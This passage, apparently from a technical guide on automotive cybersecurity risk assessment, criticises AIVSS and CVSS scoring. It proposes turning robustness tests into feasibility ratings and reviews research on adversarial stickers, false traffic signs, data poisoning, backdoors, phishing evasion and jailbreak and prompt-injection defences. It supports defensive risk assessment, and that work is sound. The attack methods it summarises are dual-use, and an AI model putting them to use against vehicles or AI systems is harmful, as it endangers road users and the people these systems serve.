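T depends on exploit maturity. It is 1 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 for a proof of concept (the default) and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. M is 1 without effective countermeasures, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

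In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal through conversation until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1 and the factors sum to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and with M = 1 the result is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the flaw from low to high severity. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the underlying flaw would achieve little.

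### Problems with the formula

The base score in the example is wrong. OWASP sets user interaction to "active" because the attacker must hold a conversation, but this metric covers only people other than the attacker. Llama made the same mistake in the study of 56 attacks, and the researchers corrected it. With user interaction set to "none", the base score is 6.3 and the final score is 8.6. The uplift falls from 5.0 to 2.3, so just over half of the apparent effect of the agent's abilities disappears.

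Small changes in the factors also affect the result. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because its goal changes during the conversation. Under OWASP's definitions, though, a score of 1 requires an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or generate or run code. A score of 0.5 fits better and, with the original base score, lowers the result to 6.7, which is medium.

Some facts affect the score twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the base score of 9.4 already includes a high impact on subsequent systems because the agent is connected to internal development tools. The same connections then receive full points for tools and for interaction with other agents. A requirement for human approval can also count twice, once by lowering autonomy and again as a countermeasure in M.

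Little evidence supports the weights. All ten factors count equally, although nothing shows that opacity adds as much to severity as autonomy does. OWASP describes the value of 0.67 for strong countermeasures as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report results. This value limits scores to 6.7, so a team that claims strong countermeasures can never have a high or critical finding. OWASP's December 2025 survey of its contributors ranked the types of risk and did not test the formula.

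The formula also brings scores closer together. With factors of 6.5 and the default T, a one-point difference between two base scores shrinks to 0.37 points. The base scores of OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, but their final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are critical. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so the system cannot rank those seven. In the attack potential table, scores for attacks on language models cluster at the low end instead, with many close to zero.

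Exploit maturity has little influence on the AIVSS score because its factor, T, affects only the uplift. OWASP scores a compromised software library at 9.3 before the uplift and 9.7 after it. Without a known exploit, CVSS alone would lower the 9.3 to 8.1, but AIVSS would still give 9.5.

The main problem with using AIVSS in a TARA is that it mixes feasibility with impact. The base score already combines the two, and the factors add more of both. For example, control through natural language makes an attack easier, and access to powerful tools makes its consequences worse. A team that used the AIVSS score as a feasibility rating and then combined it with severity would count impact twice.

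### Using the scores in a TARA

A published CVSS score is still useful for a flaw like the one in the model-loading library, but the team should take only the access metrics from it, as Annex G does. To use a version 4.0 score with Annex G, the team can convert it approximately by treating attack complexity as high if either complexity is high or attack requirements are present, and by treating both passive and active user interaction as "required".

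The two versions of the library flaw differ more in feasibility than in CVSS score. When a service loads uploaded files automatically, E is 3.89 and the feasibility is high. When an engineer has to open the file, E is 1.83 and the feasibility is low, although the CVSS severity is still 8.4. A team that sorted its attack paths by CVSS score would place the two close together.

If a customer requires a CVSS score for the sticker attack, the team should publish the individual metrics with the score and state how it interpreted the integrity impact. The feasibility rating should still come from the attack potential table.

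OWASP's ten factors work better as a checklist than as a sum. For the voice assistant, the entries for tools and autonomy would show that it can open the windows without the driver's approval. After the carmaker adds a button that the model cannot operate, autonomy for that function falls to 0, and the team can record this change without calculating a score.

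## Turning robustness test results into a feasibility rating

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. Robustness tests measure this, but usually under a fixed perturbation limit, the largest change the attacker may make to an image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a test of a model that its developers had trained on adversarial images. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3.1% of its range, the model still classified 47% of the images correctly.

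A rater cannot convert that figure into points. A sticker greatly changes a small part of the picture, so the limit does not describe it. The figure also omits how long the attack took to develop, what skill it required, and whether a car using the model would have braked. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that common robustness metrics poorly indicate how models perform against real-world attacks. A feasibility rating describes the least effort needed to produce the hazard, so the team has to plan its tests around that effort.

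### From test results to a sum

The procedure proposed below applies the factor table in ISO/SAE 21434 to test results. It has no track record in real assessments.

1. Write down the attack path, including the product version, the place where the attacker acts and the conditions in which the car approaches.
2. Count a try as a success only if the hazardous behaviour follows. For the sticker, the car has to enter the junction without braking. A wrong label in a few frames is not enough, because the car may still remember the sign.
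3. Run the attack with different resources. Vary the attacker's knowledge of the model, the number of queries, the computing power and the hours of skilled work.
4. Keep every combination of attack and resources whose success rate reaches a threshold set before the tests.
5. Convert the resources of each remaining combination into levels of the five factors.
6. Take the lowest sum.

As a formula, the attack potential A is

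A = min (T + X + K + W + Q), taken over all tested attacks with s ≥ θ

s is the measured success rate and θ is the threshold. The letters in brackets are the points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment.

In step 5, several people can split the skilled hours, just as several processors can split the GPU-hours. An attack that takes 120 skilled hours scores 4 points for time if one expert works on it for three weeks, but only 1 if three experts in the same field finish it in a week. The assessment team should use the lower score.

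The calculated attack potential is the minimum across the tested attacks that reach the threshold, so testing another attack can lower it but not raise it. It is therefore an upper limit on the actual attack potential, so the true feasibility may be higher than the rating. If no tested attack reaches the threshold, the formula gives no value, which is different from a very low feasibility.

Teams can save effort by testing the attacks with the lowest sums first. Once an attack with a sum of 13 or less reaches the threshold, the feasibility is high and further tests cannot change the rating.

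### Four tested stickers

Suppose a team tests four versions of the sticker attack on a closed track, with 100 approaches per version and a threshold of 10%. All figures are invented.

| Tested attack | Approaches without braking | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman prints a downloaded pattern, one day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
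| Expert uses a public substitute model, one week, no trials on the camera | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Expert uses a public substitute and a camera unit on a bench, three weeks | 24 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Expert uses the design data, three weeks | 62 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 22 |

Only the last two attacks reach the threshold. The lower of their sums is 15, so the feasibility is medium. The most successful attack does not determine the rating, because it needs the confidential design data.

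The team has not tested a proficient attacker who works with an AI agent and the bench for a month. If that attack also reached 10%, its sum would be 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 12, and the feasibility would be high.

The rating depends on the threshold as much as on the attacks. With a threshold of 2%, the second attack counts, the minimum falls to 8, and the feasibility is again high. A threshold of 10% is defensible if the attacker wants one particular car to fail on one particular trip. The lower threshold is right for an attacker who does not care which car crashes, because a sticker can stay up for weeks. If 200 cars with this camera pass each day, a success rate of 3% means about six failures to brake every day.

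### How many failed tries are enough

The downloaded pattern failed in all 100 approaches, but its success rate may still be above zero. The chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, gives an upper bound on the success rate p. The 95% bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

One hundred failures therefore leave an upper bound of about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures with no successes, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

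The approximation is too rough for very small samples. In Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars, an attack that failed in all three drives could still have a success rate of up to 63%, so the results are better evidence about the whole set of attacks than about any one sticker.

The same caution applies when an attack succeeds only a few times. The second attack succeeded in 3 of 100 approaches, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.6%. This is below the 10% threshold, so the team can exclude the attack. If the threshold were 5%, the upper bound would exceed it even though the measured rate is only 3%, and the team would need to test more approaches before excluding the attack.

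These bounds assume independent tries. One hundred approaches to the same print on the same sunny afternoon are not independent, because they test only one pattern in one kind of light. The team learns more from testing ten patterns on ten days. The bound also covers only the attack tested, so a better method could still succeed often after 3,000 failures with a poor one.

### An early attempt to measure effort

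In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier measured an attacker's effort directly. They trained a small, undefended network to recognise German road signs on a desktop computer with one ordinary graphics card. They used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to poison half of the training images so that the network would assign images with a trigger to one chosen class. Accuracy was 0.94 on the original data and 0.06 on the poisoned data.

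The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory. These measures have no common unit, so Schröder and Breier concluded that a single number cannot express the effort.

The measurements are hard to interpret. The 1,037 seconds include training the network, which the developer would do anyway. A step can be as small as choosing a trigger or as large as training a second model. The study's damage score of 4.62 is also wrong, because it is the sum of four values that cannot exceed 1 each. The published figures give 3.89.

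A larger gap is that the study did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to access half of a carmaker's training images. Seventeen minutes of computing scores 0 for elapsed time, and running a toolkit suggests a proficient attacker, but the difficulty of getting the images would decide the rating.

Time and expertise have no common unit, so a committee decided how many points a month or an expert is worth in the attack potential table. A team should keep the raw measurements next to the sum so that someone can convert them again if the scale changes.

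### Three scoring methods from research

Other researchers have combined several quantities into one score for attacks on machine learning. Their methods differ mainly in how much they rely on tests of the system itself.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) uses a questionnaire and published attack success rates instead of robustness tests. The system's owner answers questions about one type of attacker, such as how easily that attacker could alter the model's inputs. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1. The software multiplies the answers relevant to an attack, rescales the product to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the average success rate of similar attacks in published papers. It then combines the scores for the digital and physical versions of the attack and multiplies the result by the impact.

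As written, the rescaling formula always gives the most feasible attack on a system the value 1, even if every attack on that system is hard, so the score can rank attacks on one product but not compare two products. The printed formula for impact also gives lower values for more severe harm, contrary to the accompanying text, and needs correcting before reuse. A language model extracted the success rates from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

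Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six real systems. The people who worked on the systems agreed with the rankings, and three experts rated the overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The experts had seen the results before judging them, which makes agreement more likely. The experts also recommended adding a question about the number of queries, an important part of the effort that the questionnaire had left out.

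Bitton and colleagues based their score on expert opinion. Eight specialists compared attack attributes in pairs, for example by deciding which of two kinds of access is harder to get and by how much. Experts whose own answers were inconsistent had to revise them. The researchers turned the comparisons into weights, averaged them over the experts, and calculated each attack's severity as a weighted average. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as strong.

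Black-box evasion attacks ranked among the most severe because they require little of the attacker. Poisoning attacks scored low because the attacker has to write to the training set. Even strong agreement among experts can rest on an assumption that turns out to be wrong. The low score for poisoning was reasonable in 2021, but two years later Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an attacker can get pictures into a public dataset.

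In *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, Yamaguchi (2023) did test the systems. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. For each attack method, Yamaguchi multiplied a measured error rate by an assumed frequency, 0.9 for methods in a public toolbox and 0.7 for others. Yamaguchi then took the best method in each scenario, multiplied its result by assumed probabilities for the other steps, such as putting up a sticker, and calculated a weighted sum over the branches. Yamaguchi also calculated the smallest number of queries that any black-box branch requires.

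For a road sign classifier, the tree gave an attack probability of 0.0000539 and a minimum of 215 queries. The probability is less precise than it looks. The assumed probabilities for the conventional steps lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so changing one of them can change a scenario's result tenfold. The error rates come from only 50 test pictures, so even a method that never succeeded in those tests could have a true error rate of up to about 6%.

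| Method | Inputs | Calculation | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | questionnaire, published success rates | product of feasibility, success rate and impact | opinions of system owners and three experts on six systems |
| Bitton and colleagues | pairwise comparisons by eight experts | weighted average | agreement between the experts |
| Yamaguchi | measured error rates, assumed probabilities | best method per scenario, weighted sum over branches; minimum number of queries | trials on three image classifiers |

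None of these validations compares the scores with the effort of real attackers. The minimum number of queries comes closest to what a feasibility rating needs, because it measures the easiest attack by a resource the attacker has to use up.

One of Yamaguchi's trials also shows that a team can misjudge a defense by testing too few attacks. Training a clothing classifier on adversarial pictures made most attacks through substitute models fail, but one query attack became more successful, and the overall attack probability rose from 0.00105 to 0.00158. A team that had tested only attacks through substitute models would have recorded an improvement. With a query limit, the probability fell to 0.0000279, but this result follows from the assumption that every attack above the limit fails. An attacker with several accounts might get around the limit.

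### Why weak tests flatter a defence

A low success rate can mean that the model resists attack or that the test attack was poor. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, so the usual attack software missed errors that the models still made. The researchers then adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

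They list several signs that a test attack is not working properly:

- An attack that changes the picture in one step beats one that improves it over many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- Some pictures resist even when the attack may change them without limit.
- Random changes find errors that the calculated attack misses.
- A much larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

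A team can look for these signs in its own results, or a supplier's, before it relies on a failed attack.

Researchers made the same mistake when evaluating defences for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed collections of known attack texts or generic attack software, and most had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the rate against one filter was 71%.

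One of the defences compares two runs of the model and relies on the attacker not knowing how the second run works. An automated attack without this information succeeded in 76% of cases, and one with full knowledge of the published defence succeeded in 95%. Since that knowledge is public, the second attack scores no points for it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them. If the result matters, a team should therefore give skilled testers the details of the defence and time to work against it.

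These success rates are not feasibility ratings, because the study by design gave attackers ample computing power and did not examine how hard each defence was to break. A rater can conclude from them that a near-zero success rate for fixed attack texts is no evidence that a defence resists attack. The effort needed to break a defence has to be measured separately, using attacks adapted to it.

### When a defence only slows the attack

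Some defences slow an attack without correcting any of the model's errors. Athalye and colleagues got past one such defence, gradient masking, by replacing part of the attack's calculation with an approximation. The attack often needed more steps, but it still found pictures that fooled the model. A model is robust within a given limit if no picture within that limit fools it, so a defence that only lengthens the search does not make the model more robust.

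Nasr and colleagues similarly do not regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. The factor table leads to the same judgement. An attack that requires one day (0), an expert (6), public information (0), easy access (1) and the cluster (4) scores 11, which means high feasibility.

Unlike robustness, feasibility depends on time, so a delay can add points if it moves the attack into a longer time bracket in Annex G. Before counting those points, the team should check whether the fastest known attack is also delayed and whether the attacker could split the work across more rented processors.

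### No credit for unproven resistance

Breier and Hou give vehicle hardware no points for resistance that nobody has demonstrated, and this rule can be extended to machine learning. A sign recognition model with a filter in front of it may be hard to fool, but until somebody has tested the filter, the rater should score the attack as if the filter were absent.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* distinguishes three kinds of support for a claim of resistance:

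| Support | What it consists of | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | a written reason with its assumptions | little harm, no realistic access, or an easier path that will remain |
| Documented evidence | a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or a third party | serious harm confined to the attacked unit |
| Demonstrated evidence | test results for hardware and software representative of production, open to the team's review | serious harm that can spread to other units, or a published attack on similar components |

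A description of a defence's design does not count as evidence that it works. Breier and Hou cite a cipher with a parity check that detects single flipped bits but was ineffective against a laser, because a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. A camera filter can fail similarly if its developer planned for one kind of pattern and the attacker uses another.

The sticker attack needs demonstrated evidence because its safety impact is severe and one pattern may work on every car with the same camera. Without tests, it keeps the follower's 9 points and its high feasibility rating. The team's own tests can raise that sum, but only to the level that results from the strongest attacks support.

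If the owner retrains a model on adversarial inputs, the software described in *FRAME* multiplies the risk score by the attack success rate that published papers report for retrained models. In one example, a rate of 30% lowered a score from 5.984 to 1.795, although nobody had attacked the retrained system. The calculation also counts attack success twice, because the original score already includes the success rate before retraining. If retraining cut the rate from 60% to 30%, the score should halve, but the formula reduces it by 70%.

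The main objection to the no-credit rule is that few companies can afford to test every model against every attack. A team that leaves most models untested will rate most of their attack paths high, which is little help in deciding what to fix first. Requiring tests only where a successful attack could cause serious harm reduces the burden. A written argument may be enough for a camera that only shows the driver the speed limit, but if the camera controls braking, the team should either pay for the tests or accept the high rating.

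## Checking laboratory results against what attackers do

A robustness test measures the effort that researchers needed to fool a model. There is evidence that a feasibility rating based on research papers can be too high, because attackers may lack access that the researchers had, or too low, because attackers may know an easier way to cause the same harm.

### Attackers who guess

Many published attacks compute gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. At a research seminar in July 2022, participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess" instead. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

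A security company then gave the researchers data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to identify fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority differed from everything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

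The project page of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. A case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, appears to cover the same pages. According to the copy on PromptRiskDB, the attackers changed the style of the company name 25 times, blurred the logo 23 times and cropped it 20 times. Counts for all the types of change total 147, so some pages probably combined several. The changes fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, although other parts of the detector reportedly still caught the pages. Blurring a logo takes a layman a few minutes, so an attack on that one model would score close to 0.

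However, the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-computed attack would make the detector confident that the page is harmless, so nobody would check it by hand. The absence of gradient attacks among the 9,000 pages is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

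They also found that the attack needing the fewest queries isn't always the fastest. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A rater who counts elapsed time might give the third-place team's attack fewer points, even though it used more queries.

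Research papers rarely report how much money and work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human work. A rater who relies on a paper to score the time and expertise an attack needs is therefore usually guessing.

Real products can also be harder to attack than the models in papers. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The early layers block large-scale attacks, such as long series of queries. The attacker also sees the result only after a delay, and so learns little from each attempt.

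### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners what outsiders can access. They recruited 271 people who work with AI, mostly through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and 201 answered every question. The researchers compared the answers with the access that published attacks assume. The comparison covered six types of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, and two that infer facts about the training data.

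The study describes all six attack types as relevant in practice because, for each type, at least some participants gave outsiders the access that the attack needs. The access needed for white-box evasion existed in 4.1% of cases, and the access needed for black-box evasion existed in 34.6%. The study did not count how often anyone carried out the attacks.

The researchers concluded that papers are often too generous to the attacker, partly because of the number of queries.

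| Queries open to outsiders | Share of participants | Black-box evasion papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – |
| under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| no answer | 19.1% | – |

Most papers thus study attacks that need a number of queries few products allow. Adding up the shares shows that an attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the participants' systems, and one that needs 100 would be possible against about 29%. The difference is small because many products that allow more than 100 queries set no limit at all. Reducing the requirement to a handful of queries would increase the share more.

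The criticism of poisoning research is now dated. Grosse and colleagues compared their participants' answers with 16 papers in which the attacker alters at least 10% of the training data, whereas only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could reach their training data. Souly and colleagues have since planted a backdoor with 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the training text. Many participants who kept their final dataset closed also took part of it from public sources, and nearly half fine-tuned models from third parties. An attacker can tamper with those sources or models without access to the dataset itself.

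Most participants worked for companies in Europe or North America, and only 9.2% worked in the car industry or for its suppliers. They also reported only the access they knew about. A carmaker could truthfully report that outsiders can't query its camera model, even though anyone can give the model an input by holding a sign in front of the camera. The survey gives assessors a reason to check what access a particular product allows, but they can't use its averages in place of that check.

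### The dispute over intrusion detection

Many network intrusion detection systems now use machine learning to watch traffic for signs of an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that detectors that change over time are especially hard to evade. It also cites an overview of techniques that can generate realistic examples to deceive these systems, so researchers disagree about how practical the attacks are.

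*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), a draft circulated for comment, tests about 2,200 configurations of a network intrusion detector against three gradient attacks. The configurations differed in the number of layers, the number of traffic features and other design choices. Small neural networks with few features were the hardest to fool, and did better than deeper ones trained on adversarial inputs. Reducing the features to 12 somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic.

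The tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the model (white-box access) and direct control over the features. elShehaby and Matrawy chose white-box access as a worst case, but they call it highly unrealistic because outsiders can neither see nor query an internal detector. An attacker on a real network has to send traffic that produces the desired features and still carries out the attack, which is harder than editing the feature values directly.

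The argument about access is convincing for a detector that a company builds for itself and keeps inside its own network. It is weaker for a product on sale, such as a detector in a car, because an attacker can buy a copy and test against it in private. The stealthy attack by ud din and Ahmed got past five learned detectors in simulation without gradients from any of them. White-box access is unrealistic in many laboratory attacks, but a rater should not conclude from this that evasion itself is impractical.

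Laboratory results can also make an attack look less feasible than it is. elShehaby and Matrawy considered only gradient attacks, so their results do not rule out gradient masking. A supplier who adopts their design should get credit for it only after someone has also tested it against attacks that work without gradients.

### Tests on production cars

For traffic signs, tests on commercial cars provide better evidence than surveys and incident records. Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations on such cars, and two worked. The original papers on the attacks used in those two had reported transfer in only 18.9% and 46.1% of cases, so a team cannot choose which attacks to test by published transfer rate alone. The methods that hid a stop sign from a car failed to hide a speed limit sign from the same car.

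The sign memory in three of the four cars affects attackers differently, depending on their goal. Suppose the car passes m stretches of road while the sign is in view, and recognising the sign in any one of them is enough for the car to remember it. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x, then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)^m

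If there are five stretches and x is 50%, an attacker hides a real sign in about 3% of approaches and makes a false sign appear in about 97%. To hide the real sign in more than half of the approaches, the attacker would need an x of about 90%.

Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of the formula to three hiding attacks with white-box access. One attack fooled the model in 87.1% of camera frames on average, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign from the whole system was 45.1%. The success rates of the other two attacks fell to 6.6% or less at the system level.

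The formula treats the stretches as independent, so it probably overstates how hard hiding is. The print and the light hardly change during one approach, so a sticker that works at 30 metres is more likely to work at 20. The road tests are consistent with this, since the only car the stickers fooled had such a memory, and both successful stickers fooled it on all three drives.

A follow-up, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested false signs on two production cars. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that a car's camera system classifies as a traffic sign but most people do not. They had no access to the cars' software, and drove past the pictures ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing,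 in 97% of the drives. Each picture took 27 minutes of computing to make.

The two studies used different cars and methods, so the attacker's goal does not explain the whole gap between the stickers' 6.67% and the false signs' 97%. The direction of the gap still agrees with the formula. Ma and colleagues also counted a drive as a success when the sign appeared on the display. They observed braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs.

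That distinction matters because a wrong output from one component may do no harm. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency vehicle lights affect driver assistance, cites a warning that component errors do not necessarily cause effects such as collisions. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly tested attacks on single components and have done little work on sensor fusion, the step that reconciles data from cameras, radar and other sensors.

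Wang and colleagues could not test whether map data would defend against the attacks, because they put their signs on the roof of a car park, where no map records a stop sign. On a public road, a car that combined its camera with a map might still register the sign. The researchers doubt that maps influenced their results, because the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition mention only the camera, though a carmaker knows whether its own product uses map data.

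The study also tested only four car models, each from a different brand. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands. They do not know why one car was so vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that it may run an older recognition model because new designs take years to reach production.

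### What a lack of incidents means

The record of crashes caused by adversarial stickers could be empty for several reasons even if the attack were easy. An empty record is therefore not enough to support a low feasibility rating, though a carmaker may argue that it is.

Companies may not notice attacks, or may not report them. Grosse and colleagues asked how detectable attacks are, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. They also point to an earlier survey in which practitioners reported both evasion and poisoning, so a search of one public database misses cases. After a collision at a junction, the car's log might show no stop sign. An investigator who did not suspect the sticker would have little reason to treat the crash as an attack.

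Attackers may also not have needed gradients so far, since a phisher who can evade detection by blurring a logo has no reason to compute them. Once the defender has dealt with blurred logos, attackers may turn to the next easiest method, which could be a computed one. An attacker without gradients may still use automation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one, which requires computing power but no knowledge of the model's internals.

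A new attack has no history of use, so the lack of past incidents doesn't indicate its cost. Carlini and colleagues found no traces of anyone having poisoned a public dataset through expired domains, although the attack was already cheap.

### Rules for the rater

The rater should begin with the simplest attacks that could cause the same harm, including those that involve no machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found that attackers have methods other than generating adversarial examples. Since the highest-rated attack path determines the overall rating, an analyst who starts with the research literature may spend weeks on a path that does not affect the result. People who work in the field where the product is used, such as fraud investigators or road maintenance crews, are likely to think of simple attacks that a machine learning specialist would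 miss.

If an attack developed on a substitute model fails on the product, the result is evidence about that attack only. A team that tested only the four stop-sign patterns that failed on the vulnerable car would have called the car robust. Failure to hide a real sign is also no evidence that the same camera would reject a false one. The team should therefore record the software version, the type of sign and the attacker's goal, as well as the method and the substitute model.

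An absence of incidents is evidence about attackers' motivation and the frequency of attacks. It should add no points to any of the five factors, because an attack requires the same work whether or not anybody has tried it. The team can note the incident record next to the rating and use it to decide which of two equally rated paths to treat first. A documented incident is more informative because it proves that somebody carried out the attack and may reveal how. If the account describes the tools and the time spent, the rater can score them directly.

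If a paper assumes the attacker has unrealistic access, that is a reason to change the access rating, as with the sticker's design data, rather than to discard the attack.

### The stop-sign sticker again

For the sticker, these rules change the order of work more than the numbers. All values in the table are illustrative.

| Attack on the stop sign | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
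|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the sign with a bin bag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | high |
| Put plain tape on the sign, after a week of guessing and trying on the attacker's own car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | high |
| Compute a sticker on a public model and test it on a camera unit for three weeks | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | medium |

Covering the sign with a bin bag, like unscrewing it, determines the feasibility rating for any threat scenario worded as "someone tampers with the sign and the car does not brake". The bag also hides the sign from the driver, who might otherwise have intervened. To find out what the machine learning model adds to the risk, the team has to define a narrower scenario in which people can still read the sign and only the camera fails to recognise it.

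In that narrower scenario, the team considers the tape first. The tape counts only if it makes the car miss the sign often enough to reach the team's threshold, which nobody can tell from a paper about computed patterns. The team can find out with a small test, giving a few colleagues without machine learning experience some tape, a stop sign and a car on a closed track. If any arrangement of tape they try reaches the threshold, the feasibility is high and the computed sticker no longer affects the rating. If none does, the 15 points and the medium rating stand for now.

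The failures on commercial cars and the lack of recorded incidents do not raise the score of 15 points. Because of the evidence on false signs, the assessment needs a separate threat scenario, in which the car brakes or slows down for a sign that is not there. This attack scores 1 point for taking a week, 6 for requiring an expert, and 0 each for using public information, using standard equipment and putting the picture on the attacker's own van, a total of 7. Its feasibility is high, provided that the picture works on this camera, so a team that rated only hidden signs would miss the easier attack.

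Looking at simple attacks first can also change the choice of countermeasure. Retraining the model may help against computed stickers but does not help when a bin bag covers the sign. A map of stop sign locations could help against bags, tape and stickers, and a car that checked the map before accepting an unexpected sign might also ignore some false ones.

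## Combining feasibility with the severity of the hazard

Without the design data, the stop-sign sticker attack scores 15 points and has medium feasibility. Its safety impact is severe. ISO/SAE 21434 requires the team to combine these two ratings into a risk value but does not prescribe one method. Its annex gives a matrix and a formula as examples, and they produce different risk values for a very difficult attack that would cause severe harm.

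### The example matrix and the example formula

The formula is

R = 1 + I · F

I stands for impact and F for attack feasibility. Both scales use the numbers 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, from the lowest level to the highest. Each cell below shows the matrix value, as Unger and colleagues reproduce it, followed by the result of the formula.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
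| Severe | 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Major | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2.5 | 3 / 3.25 | 4 / 4 |
| Moderate | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Negligible | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

For the sticker, both methods give 3 if the attacker needs the design data (low feasibility), 4 if a public substitute model is enough (medium), and 5 if somebody publishes code that works on this camera (high).

If the impact is severe and the feasibility is very low, the matrix gives 2 but the formula gives 1 + 2 · 0 = 1, the same value as for negligible harm. No single number for "very low" would make the unrounded formula match the matrix, because the 2 for severe impact requires F = 0.5 and the 1 for major impact requires F = 0. The risk values that ud din and Ahmed calculated fit the numbers above, but they don't test the zero because none of their attacks had very low feasibility, so a team should check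 it in its own copy of the standard. An organisation that treats risks of 3 or higher would not treat this risk under either method. The difference matters if it accepts a value of 1 without further justification.

The formula also gives fractions, and rounding them down reproduces every cell of the matrix except the disputed one. Rounding 2.5 up to 3 would put two combinations over the treatment threshold, so the team has to choose the rounding rule in advance.

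Small differences in the feasibility rating can change the risk value substantially. If an expert needs one month of tests for the sticker, the attack scores 15 and the risk value is 4. With two months of tests, the score is 28 and the risk value drops to 2. The choice of approach can have the same effect. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) pairs the severity scale of ISO 26262 with CVSS exploitability. A rater who used this pairing for the sticker and classed it as a physical attack would also get a risk value of 2.

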